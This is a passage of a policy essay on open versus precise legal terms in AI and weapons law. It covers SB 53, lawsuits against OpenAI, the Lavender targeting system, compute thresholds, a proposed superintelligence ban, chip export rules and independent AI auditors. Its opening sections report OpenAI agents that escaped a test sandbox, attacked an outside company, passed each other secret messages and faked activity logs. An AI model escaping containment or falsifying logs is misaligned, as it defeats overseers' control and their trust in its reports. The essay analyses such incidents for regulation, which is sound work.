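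SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), compare the break-in with the law's definition of that term in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the remaining kind could apply, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

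| Condition | Reason to think the break-in met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior" | OpenAI was testing hacking in a closed environment, and had not planned an attack on a real company | It was still a hacking test, with the filters switched off |
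| The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Agents attacked an outside company without instructions to do so | The damage fell far short of a catastrophe |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence about faked logs came in a later METR report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The condition about deception therefore looks easier to meet now.

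The phrase "this behavior" is ambiguous. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit it if it means hacking, but not if it means deceiving OpenAI or attacking a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception broadly, so that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy.

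The state agreed with OpenAI that the company did not have to report the break-in, although OpenAI had already disclosed it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

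Vague wording was only part of the reason, because much of the definition was clear and excluded the break-in. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Legislators therefore knew that they were narrowing the duty, though they could hardly have foreseen this break-in.

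A different precise term would have changed the answer. If developers had had to report any case in which their model entered an outsider's computer system without permission, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, as would Anthropic and Meta, which later disclosed incidents of their own. The state would also have received reports of trivial intrusions, but Arnold and Llerena argue that this matters little when a report needs only a date and a short summary.

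Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, but that bill also tied reportable incidents to an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether this one qualified.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Its proposed wording covers conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Because the wording requires both, it might not cover agents that took over a public website without reaching anything confidential. Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

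In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

### "Unfair" practices and a public nuisance

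The attorney general, Rob Bonta, found another way to act against OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute. Both depend on terms much vaguer than "critical safety incident", and neither requires 50 casualties. The first prohibits "unfair" business practices, among others. The second, whose provisions date from 1872, lets officials act against a public nuisance, roughly anything that harms a community's health or interferes with its use of property.

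Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then gave investigators mostly public information and redacted messages.

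OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It said it takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. But the company already has to answer a subpoena and defend a lawsuit, so the vague wording of these statutes has not protected it from every consequence.

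OpenAI's own descriptions of its precautions may not protect it either, because even a vague word has some clear cases. In a joint letter of 4 August, state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment fit that description, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). People can disagree about what counts as secure, but it is much harder to argue that an environment was isolated when agents used it to reach the internet.

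Bonta also says that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, a court would not need a precise definition of "constant" to find that it fell short. But the complaint is one side's account, and a judge will have to look at what the company wrote and which tests it was describing.

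The penalty also depends on an undefined word, because the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each "violation". If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

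Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their examples include an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, so the groups may lose even if a judge thinks the companies' conduct was unfair. Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI in June, with claims including unfair practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

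### When a person approves the target

Outsiders have fewer ways to hold an army to account. The UN group's description of an autonomous weapon does not apply if software recommends a target and an officer approves it, however quickly the officer decides. SIPRI's researchers made this point about an earlier draft and cited Israel's reported use of such "decision-support systems" in Gaza as an example.

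In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with a system called Lavender. The officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

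An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 in an hour. With a 10% error rate, about 18 of them would be mistakes, and checking that the target is male would catch very few of those.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. The two accounts differ on what the analysts did, and defining "autonomous weapon" would not settle that factual dispute.

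Even if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the UN description. A government could approve every strike in 20 seconds and still keep a promise never to use autonomous weapons. Likewise, if officers approved the targets that the chatbot reportedly helped the US military find in Iran, those strikes were not autonomous, even if the officers spent only a few seconds on each.

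The limit in the definition does not look like an attempt to protect these practices. The 2012 American definition already covered only weapons that "select and engage" targets, and most debate since then has been about those weapons. The reported deletion in September 2026 of the provision on human review of such targets is more suspicious, because it came months after the US military had used AI that way in Iran. American diplomats must have known roughly what the provision would cover. But nobody has published its exact wording, and the United States also objected to new legal requirements in general, so the deletion is only moderate evidence that it wanted to shield this use.

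International humanitarian law applies to these strikes regardless of what the software is called. People who plan an attack must limit civilian harm, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. These duties are set out in Additional Protocol I. Israel and the United States have not joined it, but the ICRC regards the main duties as customary law, which binds every state.

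An army cannot meet these duties merely by having someone press a button. But "feasible" is open to interpretation, and the army is usually the first to interpret it. A commander whose troops are under fire may truthfully say that there were only 20 seconds to decide, but that would be a poor excuse if the target had been on a list for a week and was asleep at home.

A more precise rule could set a minimum for the review, as the AI Act does by requiring two people to confirm a face-recognition match. If an army had a similar duty, and had to log who checked each target, for how long and against what evidence, an investigator could compare the logs with the officers' accounts. But the army would probably want to keep the logs secret, since they could reveal its sources.

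## When does an open term serve the public better than a precise one?

An army that had to log five minutes of review for every target could comply by leaving each file open on a screen for five minutes, and investigators would find nothing wrong in the logs. The word "feasible" in the law of armed conflict would at least let a court ask what the officer had looked at. Supporters of open terms have many such examples, including some from AI law.

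### How the compute thresholds have aged

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models had reached it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. It also estimates that two models from Elon Musk's xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4, exceed 10^26, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These are all estimates, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

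The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each model in Epoch's 2025 count. At the top of the forecast, there would be eight or nine models per person.

Some capable models also fall below the line. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters a model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's line. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on common tests of knowledge and mathematics, though Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. Epoch also concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was worse at reasoning.

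Better methods explain much of this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace had continued, three years would have cut the requirement about 23-fold, so by December 2026 a company could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using less than 5 × 10^23. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be anywhere from 6-fold to nearly 150-fold.

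Compute is therefore a poor way to rank models from different years or companies. It is still useful within one company, where more compute with the same methods generally produces a better model. An open phrase such as "advanced model" does not go out of date in the same way, but only because each reader updates its meaning, and two readers may update it differently.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a small regulator. But once the largest run had grown enough, the threshold would exempt a new model trained with as much compute as last year's largest models, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

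### A ban that may cover today's models

Lawmakers who set a broad threshold can also cover more than they need to. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The pause would cover a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but not one trained with as much as DeepSeek V3.

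Critics of the bill most dislike its third category, the "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

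Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait listed in the bill. The magazine accepts that people could argue about "greatly". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research, and a doubling may or may not count as "greatly". But the magazine points out that no such adverb qualifies "automate".

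Automating "the process" could mean automating part of AI research, as a model that writes and runs experiments does, or replacing the whole laboratory. A company's lawyers would insist on the narrower reading. The press release supports the broader one, but judges would start with the bill's text. "Could lead to" is also open to interpretation. Most language models can deceive humans, since anyone can make an ordinary chatbot write a convincing lie, but a judge might decide that this kind of deception does not lead to superintelligence.

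The bill is an imperfect example of a precise line that covers too much, because its only precise line is the compute threshold. The list of traits is broad and partly vague, and broad wording can cover too much even when it is clear.

The sponsors may also want that breadth. Casar and Sanders want to stop the most advanced AI work until there are rules for it, and a definition that missed every existing model would not do that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". In reply to people who prefer to trust companies, he said voluntary commitments based on a firm's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. If companies will interpret any open term in their own favour, a legislator may reasonably prefer a rule that covers too much.

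The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have been less consistent about superintelligence itself. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced bill requires a system to outperform people. In remarks transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it exceeds people's ability "to control it or turn it off". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office similarly referred to "machines humans cannot control" in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

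| Description | AI that equals people at most tasks | AI that beats people at most tasks but has a reliable off switch | AI that is good only at hacking, and that nobody can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early summary | Covered | Covered | Not covered, unless it could disempower humanity |
| Bill as introduced | Not covered, unless it could disempower humanity | Covered | The same |
| Casar's spoken description | Covered only if nobody can control it | Not covered | Probably covered |

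The spoken description is closer to what frightens most people, but the written one is easier to test. An examiner can compare a model with people on a thousand tasks, but testing whether anyone could still switch it off might be dangerous.

Some people who want stronger regulation also think the proposal is too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he is open to a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the sponsors introduced the text, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, though Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

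The wording matters more because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Montana's court would not let the state convict a driver under "reasonable and proper", and an engineer who risks prison could fairly ask how much acceleration counts as "greatly". A legislature could keep the broad wording for a licence, where a mistake usually causes delay, and define the crime more narrowly. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That bill would need to define the term, since the present one uses it once without defining it.

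### Products built to fit under a line

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but fell below the second threshold because its connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia later modified a more powerful chip in much the same way to make the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

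The government closed the gap a year later by dropping the limit on connections. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her threat made the rule more like a standard, because the government could quickly ban exports of a chip even if it met every published limit.

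An open rule against selling China "chips suitable for advanced AI" would have been harder to design around. Nvidia would probably have had to ask officials, who could have refused the A800 at once, about each product. But such a rule would also have given officials the kind of discretion they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

Legislators can close some of the obvious loopholes in advance. A company could stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, therefore also covered models distilled from a covered model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute used to produce artificial training data.

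The public sometimes wants companies to design products that fall just within a legal limit. If a law bans a poison above a certain concentration and every manufacturer stays just below it, the law has worked, provided the limit is low enough. The A800 was a problem because the rule limited connection speed, which was a poor proxy for a chip's usefulness in AI. A company that interprets its own promise doesn't need to redesign anything, since it can decide that its existing product is acceptable.

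### What people do with flexible wording

In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (2018), Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith tested the effect of specific instructions by giving people either detailed or general ones for editing a document. They also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether anyone monitored the work and could impose a sanction, which made eight combinations. Participants could do more than the instructions required, so the researchers could measure compliance and quality separately.

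In an experiment on editing documents, the experimenters expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm the quality of the work. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than a vague standard when people needed guidance. This counts against the common claim that a detailed rule makes people do the minimum. But the experimenters knew what a well-edited document looks like. Nobody can yet write equally good instructions for making an AI model safe, and a company's safety team may know more than the regulator who would write them.

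People also need guidance when a law is unclear. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (2008), by Feldman and Alon Harel, is an experimental study of how behaviour is influenced by the choice between rules and standards, by self-interest, and by the norms people see around them. Self-interest and norms are both relevant to AI because a handful of companies watch each other closely. If four of them treat "adequate testing" as two weeks' work, the fifth will find it hard to justify two months to its investors. The standard could also rise if one company did more and embarrassed the others into following.

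People may also feel less guilty about breaking an unclear law. *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), by Feldman and Doron Teichman, shows that people respond differently to doubt about what the law requires than to doubt about whether it will be enforced. A driver who does 80 in a 50 zone and hopes to avoid the radar knows that he is breaking the law. A driver who has persuaded himself that 80 is "reasonable" may not feel he is doing anything wrong. The theory of uncertain standards assumes that both drivers calculate the chance of a fine, so it can overestimate how careful a vague law will make them.

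The best evidence on international agreements comes from *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), by Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram. Firm and flexible clauses are hard to compare because states usually save flexible language for subjects they disagree about. If governments ignore a flexible clause, they might have ignored a firm one on the same subject. Linos and Pegram got around this by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, non-binding guidance on how to set up a national human rights institution. States had almost no opportunity to water down the controversial parts of that text, so whether a clause was firm or flexible did not simply depend on how controversial it was.

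One study recorded whether the institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states either did nothing or reduced their efforts. For these governments, a flexible clause appeared to achieve no more than leaving the task out.

This seriously weakens the argument that vague wording at least gets reluctant parties started. The firm terms worked even though they weren't legally binding, which suggests that the UN group's deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" could matter even in a non-binding report. It also suggests that the phrase "context-appropriate" control will have the least effect in the countries that most want to avoid limits.

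Human rights commissions differ from weapons, however. A government can get credit for setting one up without giving up a military advantage, and a safeguard such as a fixed term of office does not become obsolete in eight months. Other institutions also review these commissions and grade them against the Principles, so a government can lose status if its commission falls short. Firm terms might have less effect where no one grades compliance. The study also measured what states set up, which may differ from how well the commissions protect people.

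### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

States have defined weapons precisely in treaties before. In 1995 the CCW states agreed by consensus on a protocol against blinding lasers. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with glasses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. That wording closes part of the gap that "primarily designed" leaves in the older protocol on incendiary weapons. The laser protocol also defines blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200.

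The trade-off was that the protocol does not cover blinding that is an incidental effect of a lawful use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. An army may therefore aim a laser at a tank's sights even if the gunner is looking through them. It may also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and several armies have since bought them.

All five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined the ban on blinding lasers. China had been marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the Pentagon had several laser programmes, but no large army yet depended on blinding people. Armies gave up little by accepting the ban, and the exclusion protected the uses they cared about, such as range-finding and guiding bombs.

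The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted in Dublin in 2008, bans a weapon that many armies had already stockpiled. A cluster munition scatters small bombs over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Norway and other governments negotiated the ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Their definition begins broadly, with any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Then come the exclusions. Flares and smoke were easy to agree on. The hardest exclusion was still an empty space in the draft that governments took to Dublin, and they filled it there with five conditions, all of which a munition must meet:

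1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each one weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each one is designed to detect and engage a single target.
4. Each one has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each one has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany, Sweden and other countries had artillery shells that met the conditions, each releasing two submunitions with sensors for finding armoured vehicles. The third condition also favours submunitions that find their own targets, a feature that later worried campaigners against autonomous weapons.

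In *The Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2009), Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes point out that because the definition in those talks started broad, a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to explain why it did not cause the same harm as the others. In Geneva, by contrast, supporters of limits on autonomous weapons have had to defend nearly every addition to the text. Starting broad also gave better evidence of motives, since each request for an exclusion came from an identifiable party and concerned a particular product. The third subparagraph of paragraph 25 would allow states to work this way on autonomous weapons, starting with the agreed description and arguing openly about air defences.

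The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the cluster munitions convention. Russia and Ukraine, which is also not a member, have used the weapons since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave. Vaguer wording would probably not have brought in the large powers, because they wanted to keep the weapons. A text loose enough for them to sign might have given the other members a reason to keep theirs too.

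In 2008 the United States instead set itself a precise limit, promising that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Pentagon could not get suitable replacements in time and dropped the deadline in 2017. Because the promise included a number, everyone could see the retreat. If the Pentagon had promised to use "reliable" munitions, it could have kept the old stock without announcing any change.

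These two treaties don't prove that a definition of autonomous weapons would have worked earlier. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) point out that the first calls for regulation relied on predictions, since existing systems had not caused much public concern, and suggest that this lack of outrage may explain the slow response. The laser protocol shows that states can act before a weapon has many victims. But states could define a blinding laser by a single effect on the eye, whereas almost any weapon can be autonomous with the right software.

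### Keeping the term open but changing who decides

Legislators who keep a term open can still choose who decides what it covers, or at least who has to prove the case. The AI Act's 10^25 compute threshold creates a presumption that a company can try to rebut. The Sanders-Casar bill could do the same by letting a company escape the pause if it showed that its model had none of the six traits, even though the model passed the compute threshold. This approach favours companies that can afford good evidence, and it requires officials who can tell good evidence from bad.

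Scheduled updates can keep a precise definition from becoming outdated. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature could leave an outdated threshold in place. Outdated thresholds have remained in force before. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer with pictures of tanks because it was fast enough to fall under American export limits meant for supercomputers. The government was already raising the limits, but a 1997 law made it wait 180 days after notifying Congress before one of the changes took effect. If a threshold expired unless officials renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to act, though a deadlocked legislature might then let a useful rule lapse.

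Officials can make an open term more predictable by publishing the reasons for their decisions. American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service how the law applies to a planned transaction, and since 1976 the agency has had to publish its answers with the names removed. Other taxpayers cannot cite these rulings as precedent, but their lawyers read them to learn how officials think. The government could do something similar for "covered frontier models" by publishing a short account of each decision that leaves out attack methods and test results. There are so few developers that readers would usually guess the company, which is a drawback, but keeping the name secret matters little once the model is on sale.

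Outside assessors can check how a company interprets its own terms. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

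An on-site outside assessor is a real improvement on self-assessment. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic's research acceleration came from numbers the public could not see, and an on-site assessor can also ask why a number is missing. Unlike METR, though, a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot choose someone else. METR can tell the public that a threshold looks crossed, but under Anthropic's policy the company's executives still decide whether it was.

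The agreed scope of an assessment may matter more than the redactions. If an assessor had been asked only to test GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking skill, it could have done that well without asking whether OpenAI's framework also required a test of long-range autonomy. A delay can also make a good report useless to anyone who wanted the information before the release. METR works inside both companies, so its mistakes, or its wish to stay welcome, could affect what the public learns about both.

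A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random part of a sample of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements.

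Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just under the legal limit when their emissions were well above it, even though the limit was a number and the auditors were outsiders. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned smoke, which a second technician can measure again, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice.

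Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. A law could change that. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines an "independent verification organization", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, Fortune reported. "Independent" is also an open term, and the Gujarat results suggest defining it by who selects the assessor, who pays and who repeats the tests.
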